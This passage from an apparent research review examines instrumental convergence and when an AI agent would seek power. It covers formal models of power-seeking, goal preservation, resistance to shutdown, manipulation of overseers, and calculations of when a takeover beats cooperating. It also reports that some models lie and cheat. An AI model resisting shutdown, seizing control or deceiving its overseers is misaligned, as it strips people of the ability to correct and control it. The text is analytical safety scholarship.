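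| Permuted inclusion | A offers more than B by inclusion once someone relabels B's outcomes | weak |
| Permuted interiority | A offers more than B by interiority once someone relabels B's outcomes | strict |

Permuted inclusion gives only weak convergence because extra lotteries can be useless. Suppose going up leads to outcomes x, y and z with probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), while going down offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping the labels x and y turns the lottery from going up into the first of these, so going down gives more power by this definition. But both lotteries available after going down make y more likely and x less likely than going up does, and the probability of z never changes. An agent therefore goes down only if it prefers y to x, and half of random agents do not.

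Tarsney uses these results to support some of Omohundro's and Bostrom's more specific claims. An agent that is destroyed has only one lottery available. If it could get the same lottery by surviving and doing nothing, then survival gives it at least as much power under the definition based on inclusion. Free information can't shrink the range of available lotteries, since the agent can ignore it. He grants that both arguments idealise. Real actions nearly always rule out some options, so the definitions based on inclusion and interiority will seldom apply exactly.

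### Options that power cannot rank

Tarsney proves that, without further assumptions about the distribution of goals, no measure of power can give every position a number such that random agents always lean towards the position with the higher number.

His proof uses two kinds of influence. To illustrate them with four outcomes, suppose a lottery decides which of four applicants gets a post. An agent may veto one applicant, leaving the other three with equal chances, or back one applicant, who then holds three of six tickets while the others hold one each. Let the agent's favourite have utility 1 and its least favourite 0, and let s be the sum of the other two utilities. Vetoing the least favourite gives an expected utility of (1 + s)/3 and backing the favourite gives 1/2 + s/6, so the veto is better exactly when s is greater than 1.

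An agent that likes three applicants equally and dislikes the fourth has s = 2, and gets 1 from the veto and 5/6 from backing. An agent that wants one applicant and finds the others equally bad has s = 0, and gets 1/3 from the veto and 1/2 from backing. A distribution can satisfy all of Tarsney's conditions and still make nearly all agents resemble the first, or nearly all resemble the second. So we can't infer from our ignorance about *which* outcomes an agent likes whether it would rather have the power to prevent one outcome or to promote one, because that depends on whether the agent is easy or hard to please.

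Turner and colleagues' POWER measure gives each position a number, but only relative to a chosen distribution, so it cannot remove the difficulty. We cannot predict from a general tendency to seek power whether an agent would choose the veto or the backing.

### When near-absolute power is within reach

The prediction is much sharper if the agent has a third option, to appoint whomever it likes. This option is worth 1 to every agent, and neither of the others can be worth more. Tarsney calls the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty absolute power. Nearly absolute power is almost as attractive. If the agent's choice succeeds 97% of the time and each other applicant gets the post 1% of the time, the third option is worth 0.97 + 0.01s. That is always more than backing is worth, and more than the veto is worth unless s is above about 1.97.

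Whether an agent seeks power still depends on what it could lose by trying. Suppose an attempt to seize the appointment gives the agent full control if it succeeds but puts the worst applicant in the post if it fails. An agent with s = 1 can get 2/3 without the attempt, so it would accept a chance of failure of up to one in three. An agent with s = 1.8 can get 0.93 from the veto, so it would accept less than 7%. Tarsney accordingly expects near-absolute power to tempt most expected-utility maximisers unless their other prospects are already very good or seeking power has very large downsides. He thinks we may learn rather little from convergence in a world where even the strongest agents can't hope for anything like that much power, and where seeking power is risky and closes off things they may want.

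In Tarsney's sense of power, one agent's power need not reduce another's. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who all want the same toppings but would defer to anyone who asked for something else, so each of them has absolute power over the pizza. When agents want different things and won't defer, power must be at least partly the ability to stop other agents, but he leaves the formal treatment of that case to others.

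### Gallow's biases

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* uses similar tools, including randomly drawn desires, but reaches a more sceptical conclusion. Gallow assumes that we expect the agent to like every possible world equally well on average, that our probabilities for how much it likes each world are symmetric around that average, and that how much it likes one world is independent of how much it likes another.

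Under these assumptions, for any two acts in a one-off decision, the agent is exactly as likely to prefer one as the other. With three or more acts the chances of being the best can differ. If the desires also follow the same normal distribution (the bell curve), acts with more predictable results have better chances. Suppose one act leads to a known world, another to one of two equally likely worlds, and a third to one of four, with no overlap between them. Their chances of being the best are about 38%, 33% and 29%. An average over several worlds tends to be middling, while a single world can be extremely good by the agent's standards. (It can be extremely bad too, but then the agent simply doesn't choose it.)

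Gallow finds two further biases when agents make a sequence of choices. First, agents with random desires lean towards acts that allow more choices later. If an agent can take one prize today or wait and choose from nine others, and its desires for all ten have the same distribution, the prize it most wants is a later one nine times in ten. Second, in many simple cases, these agents lean towards keeping their present desires. Suppose an agent can keep its desires and then choose between a and b, or change them in a way that will make it choose a. There are three possible outcomes, and the agent has kept its desires in two of them, so if its desires for all three have the same distribution, it keeps its present desires two times in three.

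Gallow denies that these biases amount to a bias towards power. An agent that acquires resources or improves its own mind doesn't obviously leave less to chance, and a plan to exterminate humanity would depend on how people responded, which is hard to predict. A world without people might also offer an agent fewer choices, because other agents force it to make decisions. And a bias towards more choices is not a bias towards survival. In one of his examples, the agent can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Random agents tend to play, because playing may lead to more choices.

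Two of the biases can also pull in opposite directions. Commenting on a draft of the paper, Gallow noted that power-seeking plans are more numerous but less predictable, and that he had no idea which effect would be stronger in the case under discussion. The answer can depend on the agent's other options. For example, a plan might have an even chance of giving the agent a choice between two prizes, and otherwise give it a third. If the only alternative is one certain prize, more than half of random agents choose the plan. But as more certain prizes are added, the share of agents choosing the plan eventually falls below the share choosing any one of those prizes, because one of many certain prizes will very likely be exceptionally good.

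He also warns against inferring "likely" from "more likely than the alternatives". Someone asked for a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but isn't likely to say either.

### Where Gallow and Tarsney disagree

Gallow's and Tarsney's results conflict less than they seem to. Gallow's even odds apply to single acts or complete plans, each of which corresponds to one lottery. Tarsney's positive results compare positions that give the agent different ranges of lotteries to choose from, and Gallow also finds uneven odds when he considers such positions.

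They do disagree about what the comparison shows. Gallow objects that if power means a drawback-free ability to pursue one's ends, then it is trivially useful. Drawback-free birthday candles are useful in the same sense, and nobody expects robots to hoard them. Like Thorstad, he adds that an agent may not pursue what would help it, because the pursuit has drawbacks. Some people reply that a superintelligent agent would face smaller drawbacks, but this assumes something about its desires, since a drawback is something the agent doesn't want. Tarsney responds to the triviality objection by pointing out that his agents will sometimes give something up or take risks for power, as in the valley. How much they will give up depends on their goals, and he doesn't calculate how often random agents would make a given sacrifice.

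Tarsney and Gallow differ more deeply over what an outcome includes. In Tarsney's tree, both branches can lead to the same coin toss between forest and farmland. Gallow thinks that real choices are "grand world" decisions, in which a full description of each outcome includes the act the agent chose. An agent calculating the digits of pi might dislike taking time off to repurpose humanity's atoms, and a model should allow for that. But if outcomes include which branch the agent took, the coin toss on the left is no longer among the lotteries on the right. Inclusion and interiority then never rank two options at the same fork, and absolute power becomes impossible, because an agent that has gone right can't bring about an outcome in which it went left.

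Tarsney agrees that absolute convergence would fail for agents that care about their own actions. But he suggests that, under complete ignorance, an aversion to seeking power is no more likely than an attraction to it, so such agents might still lean towards power. A simple calculation supports him but shows that this tendency can be weak. Suppose more power improves the expected result by 0.1, and the agent's feeling about the act itself is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 1. The agent then chooses more power 55% of the time. If the feeling ranges only from −0.2 to 0.2, the figure is 75%, and if it never exceeds 0.1 in either direction, the agent practically always chooses more power.

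The dispute is largely about how much agents care about the route compared with the result. Gallow's independence assumption makes the route matter as much as anything else, because two worlds that differ only in the agent's route get unrelated utilities. The Russian roulette example relies on this, since the agent has to value safety now, safety after one round and safety after two rounds as though they were unrelated outcomes. Few recognisable goals treat the route this way. An agent that wants paperclips will value two worlds with equally many paperclips alike, or nearly so, whichever route it took. Even if outcomes include the route, as Gallow holds, independence should be rejected for agents with consequentialist objectives.

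### Which distribution over goals?

The choice of distribution changes the answers even before we consider training. Gallow assumes symmetry about the average, so for every agent that is easy to please, there is an equally likely one that is correspondingly hard to please. In the case of the four applicants, this makes the veto and the backing equally likely, whereas Tarsney's weaker conditions leave the odds open. Ignorance alone doesn't obviously justify Gallow's assumption about the shape of preferences.

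People may also know more than this about what an agent will want. The orthogonality thesis concerns which goals are possible and doesn't imply anything about how likely each one is. Developers choose the tasks they train systems on, and those choices are evidence about the systems' goals. If a company trains an agent to book flights, there is reason to think that it will favour getting passengers to their destinations over stranding them, and a distribution that treats the two alike ignores that evidence. Gallow calls this kind of objection fair but sets it aside, granting for the sake of argument that the desires of a system built without careful planning are like a random draw. Tarsney also says he has given no reason to think that the goals of actual agents will be close to random.

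Tarsney takes the random draw to describe a default tendency, which matters only if developers can't be confident that they have trained it away. Suppose developers are 95% confident that training has given an agent goals under which it wouldn't take control, and they treat the remaining 5% as a random draw. If the agent can easily gain near-absolute power, almost all random goals favour taking it, and the overall probability that the agent would take control is a little under 5%. The symmetry argument contributes very little to this figure, which comes almost entirely from the developers' estimate of how often training fails, and that estimate has to rest on evidence about training.

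The failures need not be random either. The agent in CoinRun that ran to the end of the level had learned a goal close to the one its trainers rewarded. Training can also encourage power-seeking. Ngo and colleagues point out that power often helps a system get results that earn reward, so penalising visible power-seeking might teach it to seek power discreetly or where supervisors watch less closely. A symmetric distribution could therefore understate the danger as easily as overstate it.

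Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in a reply to critics, describe Gallow's results as holding at least under total ignorance about the goals of AI systems, and they regard how strong convergence arguments are as an open question. Thorstad presents his case for substantive assumptions about agents as an extension of Gallow's, and adds that technical assumptions about how developers build the systems may play a major part. Tarsney's results for near-absolute power are a partial exception, since they require little information about what the agent wants. They still assume that the agent maximises expected utility, that it cares mostly about results, and that it has to give up little to gain that power.

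### Must a rational agent keep its goals?

Gallow found goal preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require it. They distinguish means-rationality (adopting suitable means to one's ends) from ends-rationality (choosing ends for reasons). In their view, the convergence thesis concerns only means-rationality, and abandoning a goal never amounts to failing to take a required means to a goal the agent has.

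A critic in an online discussion of the paper simplifies one of its examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal overnight. She paints on the first day, doesn't press the button, and on the second day no longer cares about the wall. According to the paper, she is not irrational at any moment, because she works towards her goal on the first day and no longer has it on the second.

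The critic answers that she is irrational when she decides not to press the button. At that moment she still wants a blue wall and knows there won't be one unless she presses the button, so pressing it is a necessary means to her end. The paper replies that means-rationality allows an agent to set itself up to fail at a goal it will no longer have when it fails.

For the agents in Tarsney's and Gallow's models, the critic is right. If Marian's present utility function gives a blue wall 1 and any other wall 0, and pressing the button has no downside, then pressing it is worth 1 and not pressing it is worth 0. What she will want tomorrow makes no difference, because she scores tomorrow's wall by today's utility function. Another participant in the discussion distinguishes two kinds of agent. The first maximises the expected value of Σ V₀(sₜ), which scores the state of the world at each time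 t by the values the agent has now. The second maximises the expected value of Σ Vₜ(sₜ), which scores each state by the values the agent has at that time. The second kind has no reason to guard its goals, and would do best to give itself goals that are very easy to satisfy.

Southan replied that the argument relies on neither formula. Its conclusion is only that an agent would not be instrumentally irrational to drop its goals, not that agents will do so. He also found it plausible that AI systems will judge the future by their present values, as people mostly do. But that would be a fact about the systems developers build, and it doesn't follow from the idea alone of an agent that takes the means to its ends.

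## How the horizon and the type of goal matter

An agent that judges the future by its present values may still care about only a small part of that future, or about things other than outcomes. The usual argument for power-seeking assumes a long horizon and an objective that depends only on outcomes. Carlsmith explains in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* that both matter because efforts to get and use power take time to succeed, and power is mainly useful for causing the consequences the agent wants.

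### When gaining power pays

Suppose an agent can earn 1 per step for ever. Alternatively, it can earn nothing for k steps while it tries to gain power. With probability p the attempt succeeds and the agent earns m per step from then on. Otherwise it earns nothing ever again. Steady earning is worth 1/(1 − γ), and the attempt is worth p × m × γᵏ/(1 − γ), so power pays when

p × m × γᵏ > 1.

The table gives some illustrative cases. The last column replaces the discount factor with a fixed deadline, after which the agent cares about nothing.

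| Steps without earnings (k) | Later earnings per step (m) | Chance of success (p) | γ must exceed | Shortest deadline at which power pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 2 steps |
| 10 | 2 | 1 | 0.933 | 21 steps |
| 100 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.984 | 126 steps |
| 10 | 10 | 0.05 | never pays | never pays |

In the last row, p × m is only 0.5, so the attempt isn't worthwhile however patient the agent is. A long horizon removes the loss from waiting, but the attempt is still just as likely to fail.

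A discount factor also means little until we know how long a step lasts. At γ = 0.984, the weight of a reward halves about every 43 steps, which could be 43 minutes or 43 years. The agent's speed matters for the same reason, and a horizon short enough to make a slow agent safe may not be short enough for a fast one. Suppose a step is a day, and a fast agent can finish in one day an attempt that would take a slow agent 100 days. In the third row, k then falls from 100 to 1, and the discount factor only has to exceed 0.2.

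### Short horizons and bounded tasks

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes an agent with a built-in short horizon. The agent learns about the real world but plans in a deliberately inaccurate model that stops after N steps. It will therefore never develop new capabilities whose benefits come only after more than N steps. The short horizon also makes the reward function easier to write, because a mistake in how it values events in the far future has no immediate effect on safety.

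A short horizon protects people only against power that takes a long time to become useful. Even with a horizon of two steps, the agent in the first row of the table has good reason to spend one step gaining power. For example, a trading agent that cares only about today's profit might break into another firm's computers this morning to trade faster this afternoon. If the break-in caused damage that lasted for months, the agent would ignore all the damage after today. A short horizon can therefore make an agent more reckless about lasting harm, even though it rules out slow plans.

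Bounded tasks have a similar weakness, because a task can limit how much an agent achieves without limiting how the agent achieves it. Suppose an agent has to deliver one parcel by noon, and its utility is 1 if the parcel arrives and 0 otherwise. The ordinary route succeeds with probability 0.99, but taking over the city's traffic lights would raise that to 0.995. The utility function doesn't penalize the takeover, so the agent prefers it.

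But the agent has very little to gain here, so a small risk would put it off. If tampering with the lights brought a 1% chance that someone would stop the delivery, its overall chance of success would fall to about 0.985, and it would do better to leave them alone. Bounded tasks therefore help most when people can make misconduct at least slightly risky. (Designers can also limit how hard an agent searches for improvements, which is a separate remedy.)

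Carlsmith thinks AI systems with fairly short horizons could be useful in many roles, such as monitoring other systems for suspicious behaviour and helping with alignment research. He also expects people to want some systems that pursue outcomes over several years. He sees no strong commercial reason to build an agent that cares about all galaxies for the rest of time. But by the arithmetic above, a horizon of a few years is long enough for a several-month plan to be worthwhile.

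### Preferences about more than the final state

If designers need a long horizon, they can try to change what the agent cares about instead. In *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, Byrnes separates preferences over future states from all other preferences. An agent with only the first kind compares plans by the state of the world after each plan ends, usually long after. Other preferences can depend on anything, including what happens while the agent carries out the plan.

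Byrnes illustrates the difference with a restaurant customer who repeatedly pays a cent to swap a pineapple pizza for a mushroom one and another cent to swap back. If the customer cares about which pizza ends up on the table, this is as self-defeating as Omohundro's traveller circling between three cities. But if the customer enjoys making the waiter run to the kitchen, they get entertainment for a few cents. The argument that a rational agent must maximise a utility function over final states therefore works only if we already assume that final states are all it cares about.

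Byrnes suspects that preferences purely over future states are fundamentally at odds with corrigibility. In the narrow sense he uses, a corrigible agent lets people shut it down or change its goals. It doesn't disable its off-switch, and it repairs the switch if it breaks, but it doesn't press the switch itself or persuade anyone else to. He sketches an agent that gives each plan two scores, one for how well the plan fits the idea "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips in the universe" and one for how well it fits "the humans will remain in control". The agent picks a plan that does well on both.

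The word "remain" is essential because an agent that only wanted people to end up in control could disempower them now and give them their power back much later. If the agent wants them to remain in control, it gives a low score to any plan to disempower them, however the plan ends, and to any plan to edit its own preferences or build a successor that would resist shutdown.

Byrnes admits that this would make an agent less effective, since an agent that cared only about paperclips would make more of them. He doesn't think the loss has to be severe, because people also have mixed preferences and still managed to invent rocket engines. He thinks it is a hard, open question how an agent would learn a concept like "remaining in control" and what it would do in strange situations where the concept no longer clearly applies.

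A commenter on the post raises a different problem. People who want to be able to switch an agent off care about what *would* happen if they tried. Suppose the agent most prefers a history where nobody presses the switch, then one where someone presses it and the agent stops, and lastly one where someone presses it and the agent keeps running. This agent looks corrigible, but it has a reason to manipulate people into leaving the switch alone. Byrnes suggests scoring whole histories for corrigibility and giving low scores to any that contain manipulation. That handles the example, but whoever writes the scores has to define manipulation.

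In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes (2025) returns to whether a mixed agent, which he calls an impure consequentialist, would stay mixed. One worry is that pure consequentialists would outcompete such agents. Byrnes replies that he mainly expects a single AI system to become dominant, and that an impure consequentialist could be capable enough to do this and then prevent any rival from arising. This answer is not very comforting, since it applies only after one system has gained enormous power. Another worry is that, as an agent reflects on its preferences, those about outcomes will crowd out the rest. Byrnes thinks this is probably wrong or overstated. Someone who sincerely wants to be a good friend puts intelligence and creativity into it, rather than treating friendship as a rule to follow grudgingly while looking for loopholes.

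A commenter answers that an agent still wouldn't pass some of these preferences on to its successors. An agent averse to committing murder itself has no particular reason to build successors that share the aversion, whereas an agent that wants more people to be alive does. The commenter compares the first agent to a person who hates picking up insects but is happy for someone else to do it. Byrnes replies that a preference can be about the world in general without being only about the distant future. If an agent wants people to hold power continuously, taking their power away violates that preference whether the agent or a successor does it.

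### Rules and virtues

Carlsmith puts most of his hope in motives that apply to actions. An agent with a rule against lying rejects any action that involves lying. It doesn't try to minimise the number of lies in the world, or even the number it tells, so it will refuse to lie now even if refusing leads it to tell five lies later. Carlsmith wants AI systems to follow instructions in the same way. Such a system would obey an instruction to shut down even though it couldn't obey any instructions afterwards. If it instead tried to maximise its obedience over its lifetime, it would have a reason to stay switched on.

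A rule of this kind blocks some of the routes to power, and it fails if a suitable route remains. Carlsmith discusses the "nearest unblocked neighbor" problem, in which an agent that won't lie finds a way to take control without technically lying. Any single rule therefore achieves less when the agent has more routes. If the agent gives a rule too little weight, a large enough prize will outweigh it. But an agent that treats the rule as absolute may avoid anything with the slightest chance of breaking it and become useless. Carlsmith therefore favours rules with a large but finite weight, together with outside restrictions on what the agent can do.

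We can add such a rule to the earlier calculation. Suppose the attempt to gain power always succeeds, and breaking the rule reduces the agent's utility by c units at the start. The attempt is then worthwhile only if the gain from it, (mγᵏ − 1)/(1 − γ), is greater than c. With m = 2 and k = 10, the gain at γ = 0.95 is about 4, so a penalty of 10 is enough to deter the agent. At γ = 0.99 the gain is about 81, and the same penalty is far too small. A fixed penalty that deters an impatient agent can therefore fail to deter a patient one.

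Virtue-like motives are broader than rules. An agent that tries to be a loyal friend might organise a birthday party, which requires thinking about outcomes such as whether the guests will come and whether there will be enough cake. It need not want to maximise the number of parties, or even the amount of friendship in the universe. Carlsmith describes this kind of consequentialist planning as part of acting on the virtue.

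Such motives are attractive partly because small errors in them might do less harm. Suppose designers want an agent to care about honesty, and it learns a slightly different concept, which Carlsmith calls "schmonesty". The two concepts agree throughout training but diverge in some other cases. This would be dangerous if they diverged in cases where the agent could take control, but a small difference doesn't guarantee this. Two people can disagree about strange hypothetical lies and both be trustworthy in practice. Carlsmith accepts that an unfamiliar concept makes an agent harder to predict.

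Virtues don't always remove the reason to seek power, though. An agent that works to become a better friend later, rather than acting as a loyal friend now, can use money, influence and a guarantee against shutdown, because these would help it be loyal in future. An agent that values equality might even seek enough power to enforce it on everyone. A virtue blocks this reasoning only if it governs how the agent acts now and isn't something the agent tries to maximise over time. The agent's tasks matter too. If loyalty required it to win a war for its friend, it would have all the usual reasons to gather power.

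### Indifference to when shutdown comes

The philosopher Thornley takes a narrower approach. He proposes to train agents that don't care how long they run, whatever else they care about. These agents have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is a possible life of the agent and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses the first, and it lacks a preference if it sometimes chooses one and sometimes the other.

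In practice, an agent can rarely be sure when it will be shut down, so each possible shutdown time has some probability whether the agent resists shutdown or allows it. Suppose the agent cares about paperclips and faces the following choice.

| | Allow shutdown | Resist shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of early shutdown | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Chance of later shutdown | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Paperclips if shutdown comes early | 1 | 0 |
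| Paperclips if shutdown comes later | 3 | 2 |
| Average number of paperclips | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An ordinary maximiser resists, because 1.8 is greater than 1.2. Thornley's agent compares the options separately for each length of life. Resisting leaves it with one fewer paperclip at either length, so it allows shutdown. The only advantage of resisting is that it makes the longer life more likely, and the agent won't give up a paperclip for that. Thornley compares the agent to someone at an ice-cream shop where a wheel picks the flavour. Someone with no preference between the flavours won't bribe the staff to bias the wheel.

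This blocks resistance to shutdown whenever resisting uses up something the agent could have spent on its goal, but it doesn't block other kinds of power-seeking. If seizing a second factory gave the agent more paperclips for every possible length of life, it would seize the factory, and people would have to switch it off. The agent might also accidentally prevent them from doing so, for example by building a factory on top of the only off-switch. Thornley proposes having several switches to address this.

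The agent can still be useful, because it makes long plans as though it had no influence over when it is shut down. But because its preferences have gaps, a clever sequence of trades might leave it worse off by its own standards. Thornley replies that the agent can make a plan at the start and stick to it, so it doesn't need to fill the gaps. To train such agents, he proposes giving them less reward when they repeatedly choose trajectories of the same length, while preventing them from remembering which lengths they chose before. He and his co-authors found that the method worked well on some simple reinforcement-learning agents, which is encouraging but falls far short of a test on a capable system.

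Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, shows why the gaps matter. He too argues that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to avoid shutdown, but he assumes that the agent can rank all its options on a single scale. He acknowledges that his argument doesn't apply to agents like Thornley's.

### The case against building long-term planning agents

None of these remedies has been tried on an agent able to defeat its overseers, and some researchers think nobody should try. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues discuss long-term planning agents in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024). These agents choose plans by how well they expect each plan to serve a goal over a long horizon. If people control a reinforcement learning agent's reward and may one day withhold it, a sufficiently capable agent has an incentive to remove them from the process if it gets the chance. Cohen and colleagues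 argue that long-term planning agents in general have the same incentive to deceive people and thwart their control.

Cohen and colleagues also argue that tests are unlikely to reveal the danger in sufficiently capable agents. A test in which an agent could take control would be dangerous, while a test in which it couldn't is weak evidence of what it would do if it could, especially if the agent can tell the difference. They conclude that regulators should not permit developers to build such agents, and should strictly control the resources needed to build them.

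Their case is strongest for agents that score only outcomes, have a long horizon and could succeed in taking control. It is weaker for a system that makes long plans on request but also has firm motives against taking control. But if tests can't tell the two apart, a regulator deciding whether to allow the second can't rely on its better motives. A regulator can see what a system does, and *Position* (2025) proposes to regulate AI agents by the sequences of actions they carry out autonomously. Such a rule could limit how much an agent does unsupervised, but it wouldn't reveal the agent's goals.

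### Does training on long tasks produce long-run goals?

The ability to make long plans is different from having a long-run goal, though the two are easy to confuse. *YC-Bench* (2026), a test for language models, measures the planning ability. The model runs a simulated start-up for a simulated year, over hundreds of turns, with rare and delayed rewards. It can see only the last 20 turns, so it has to keep notes about, for example, which clients try to cheat it. To do well, it must give up short-term gains for larger ones later. It might do so because it has a goal for the company's distant future or because it is following instructions to run the company, and its score would be the same in both cases.

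*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies an agent that learned to push boxes onto targets without being programmed to plan. Some of the puzzles have one box and target at the entrance to a corridor and another pair at the far end, so the agent has to foresee the long-run effects of its first moves. When the experimenters decoded plans from the agent's internal activity and altered them, its behaviour changed accordingly. On these puzzles, the alterations had an effect comparable to giving the agent more time to compute. This is good evidence that training can produce real planning, but the plans end with the puzzle, and nothing in the experiment suggests that the agent cares about what happens afterwards.

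Byrnes gives the most direct argument that training on long tasks will change what systems pursue. He thinks today's language models get most of their abilities from imitating human text, along with a good deal of ordinary human decency. He illustrates this with invented figures for a hard mathematical proof. An untrained model might produce the proof with a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰. Imitation might raise that to 0.1%, training on human or AI feedback to 1%, and training on tasks with checkable answers to 30%. In this example, imitation multiplies the probability by 10⁴⁷, and the later stages together multiply it by 300. But the last stage rewards success by any available means, and Byrnes expects that more of it will favour systems that treat people as obstacles or tools. He cites reports from users that newer "reasoning" models lie and cheat more than their predecessors.

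Those reports are weak evidence for long-run goals in particular. Byrnes notes that some early training environments had bugs that let models succeed by cheating, and a model can cheat on a coding task without caring about anything beyond the task. His argument is more convincing as a forecast about training in which imitation plays a much smaller part.

Carlsmith separates two ways that long-run goals could arise. The first is by accident. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that an AI with many strange preferences will probably have at least one that it can never fully satisfy. Carlsmith answers that an AI might not have so many preferences, and that one open-ended preference needn't outweigh everything that counts against taking control. The second, which he takes more seriously, is that developers might create long-run goals on purpose because they want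 systems that can get results over months and years. But they have most reason to build a system that pursues a distant outcome when instructed to. Such a system might plan ten years ahead in one conversation and ten minutes ahead in the next, with no lasting goal of its own.

Training on short tasks doesn't determine how far ahead an agent's goals reach either. Suppose developers reward a customer-service agent separately for each one-hour shift. One agent might care only about the current shift, while another might care about the company's profits over the next ten years and serve customers well for that reason. If both behave the same way during every shift, both goals are training-compatible in Krakovna and Kramar's sense, and the agent's behavior in training doesn't show which goal it has. But training on short tasks doesn't directly reward sacrificing this hour's results for next year's,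 so it encourages long-run goals less than training on long tasks does.

An experimenter could tell the two agents apart only by offering them something that requires a small sacrifice now and is useful only after the shift ends, such as a password to the company's accounts. The agent whose goal concerns only the current shift would turn it down, while the other would accept it unless it suspected a test.

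## When taking control beats cooperating

An agent given the password to a company's accounts might never use it. If power would help it achieve its goals, the agent has a reason to take control, but that reason has to outweigh everything else it cares about, including what it would lose if the attempt failed. Carlsmith thinks many writers skip this step, and that he left it too vague in some of his own earlier work. His 2022 report concerned systems that outperform people at things like hacking or persuasion, make plans, and understand what power would let them do. In a later essay, he sets out three groups of conditions that must hold before such a system "goes rogue", meaning it seeks power in ways its designers didn't intend.

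The first group of conditions concerns agency. The system has to choose its behaviour by comparing plans, including plans for seizing power, and stick to the chosen plan long enough to carry it out. The second group concerns motivation. The system has to care at least a little about outcomes, over a horizon long enough to gain power and use it. Carlsmith expects developers to build agents that roughly meet these conditions, because a good artificial employee would meet them. The third group concerns incentives, where he finds the case much less clear.

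### Weighing an attempt

Carlsmith compares the agent's best rogue option with its best alternative. In his example, an employee could hack into her company's payment system and steal about $10 million. She thinks she has a 50% chance of getting away with it, and if she does, she will have to live abroad under a false name. Her decision depends on how satisfied she is with her current life, how much she wants the money under those conditions, how much she dislikes lying and stealing, and how bad failure would be.

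Let S be the value of carrying on as normal, A the value of the prize, I her dislike of the means, F the value of failing and p the chance of success. She does better to steal if

p(A − I) + (1 − p)F > S.

With invented values of S = 50, A = 100, I = 20 and F = 0, she needs a chance of success above 62.5%, so she keeps her job. If a failed hack would go unnoticed, F might be 40, and any chance above 25% would be enough. A pay rise that lifted S to 60 would raise the original threshold to 75%.

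People can therefore prevent an attempt to take control by changing what the agent wants or by changing its options. Carlsmith calls these motivation control and option control. Societies use both against theft, by teaching children that it is wrong and by making it hard to get away with. Carlsmith thinks writers on alignment have focused too much on two extremes: agents that people could trust with any amount of power, and restrictions that would hold against an agent with the worst possible motives.

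The calculation becomes much simpler if an agent can take over the world easily and in many different ways. Since p is close to 1, the value of failing hardly matters. The agent can also pick a route it doesn't mind, so I is close to 0. The condition then reduces to A > S, so control only has to be slightly better than the best alternative. Even an agent that wants only a fixed number of paperclips could meet this condition, because control would let it recount them more often.

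Carlsmith finds it disturbingly plausible that the first superintelligent agent would be in this position if AI capabilities rose very fast. He doesn't think it is obvious, though, because slightly weaker AI systems would already exist, and people could use them to improve security and watch the new agent. But those weaker systems might side with the agent, even without sharing its goals, if a deal served each of them. They might also seize power separately.

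### How much closer values help

In a simple model, an agent's incentives depend on how closely its values match the intended ones. The agent's utility is (1 − e) times the intended utility plus e times a foreign utility that people don't care about. Each utility is proportional to the resources spent on it. An agent in control turns all the world's resources into intended value at a rate of 1, while people do so at a rate of 0.9. If the agent cooperates, people produce 0.9 units of intended value and no foreign value. If it tries to take control and fails, the conflict destroys everything and both utilities are 0.

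| Foreign weight e | Agent's utility if it cooperates | Agent's utility if it gains control | Chance of success must exceed | Intended utility after a successful attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.1 | 0 |

The threshold is 0.9 for every e up to 0.5. In that range, an agent in control would spend everything on intended value, just as people would, so the foreign part of its utility doesn't affect the comparison between taking control and cooperating. Above 0.5, it would spend everything on foreign value, and the threshold is 0.9(1 − e)/e.

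In the top row, the agent's goals exactly match people's. The agent still has a reason to take control, because it could use that power to produce what people want better than they can. The model leaves out any value that people place on staying in control, which would lower the agent's utility from taking over. An exact match also doesn't protect people from an agent that overestimates its chances. If the agent thinks its probability of success is 0.95 and the true figure is 0.5, people can expect 0.5 units of value instead of 0.9.

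Between e = 0.49 and e = 0.51, the threshold falls only from 0.9 to about 0.86, but the intended utility after a successful attempt falls from 1 to 0. A small change in values can therefore completely change what happens after an agent takes control, while barely affecting whether it tries. The drop is sudden because both utilities are assumed to be proportional to resources, so the agent spends everything on whichever utility has the greater weight.

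The thresholds also depend heavily on how much value is lost if the agent tries to take control and fails. If people could defeat the agent and still produce 0.8 units of intended value, the threshold would fall from 0.9 to 0.5 for an exact match, from 0.6 to about 0.14 at e = 0.6, and from 0.1 to about 0.01 at e = 0.9. An agent that shares people's values loses less by failing if people still do well afterward.

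Disliking the means makes an agent less willing to seize power, but how much less depends on its values. If any attempt lowers the agent's own utility by 0.1, an agent with an exact match never tries, because it could gain at most 0.1. At e = 0.9, the threshold rises only to about 0.21. A mild reluctance to seize power is therefore enough to restrain an agent with nearly the right values, but an agent with very different values needs a much stronger one.

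### Two agents on a grid

The model treats control as a single prize. Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, study smaller advantages by simulating two agents that move around a grid. Agent H represents a human and Agent A represents a powerful AI. Agent H first learns the best policy for each of many randomly drawn goals, without a trained opponent. The experimenters then freeze those policies and train Agent A against them, because they assume AI systems will learn much faster than people. For every combination of positions, they calculate each agent's POWER, the average reward it can expect across many possible goals, using a definition adapted from Turner and colleagues.

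In a maze with 31 open cells, the two agents' POWER was negatively correlated even though their goals were uncorrelated, so positions that were good for one agent tended to be bad for the other. The correlation was about −0.54 with a discount factor of 0.1 and about −0.32 with a discount factor of 0.99.

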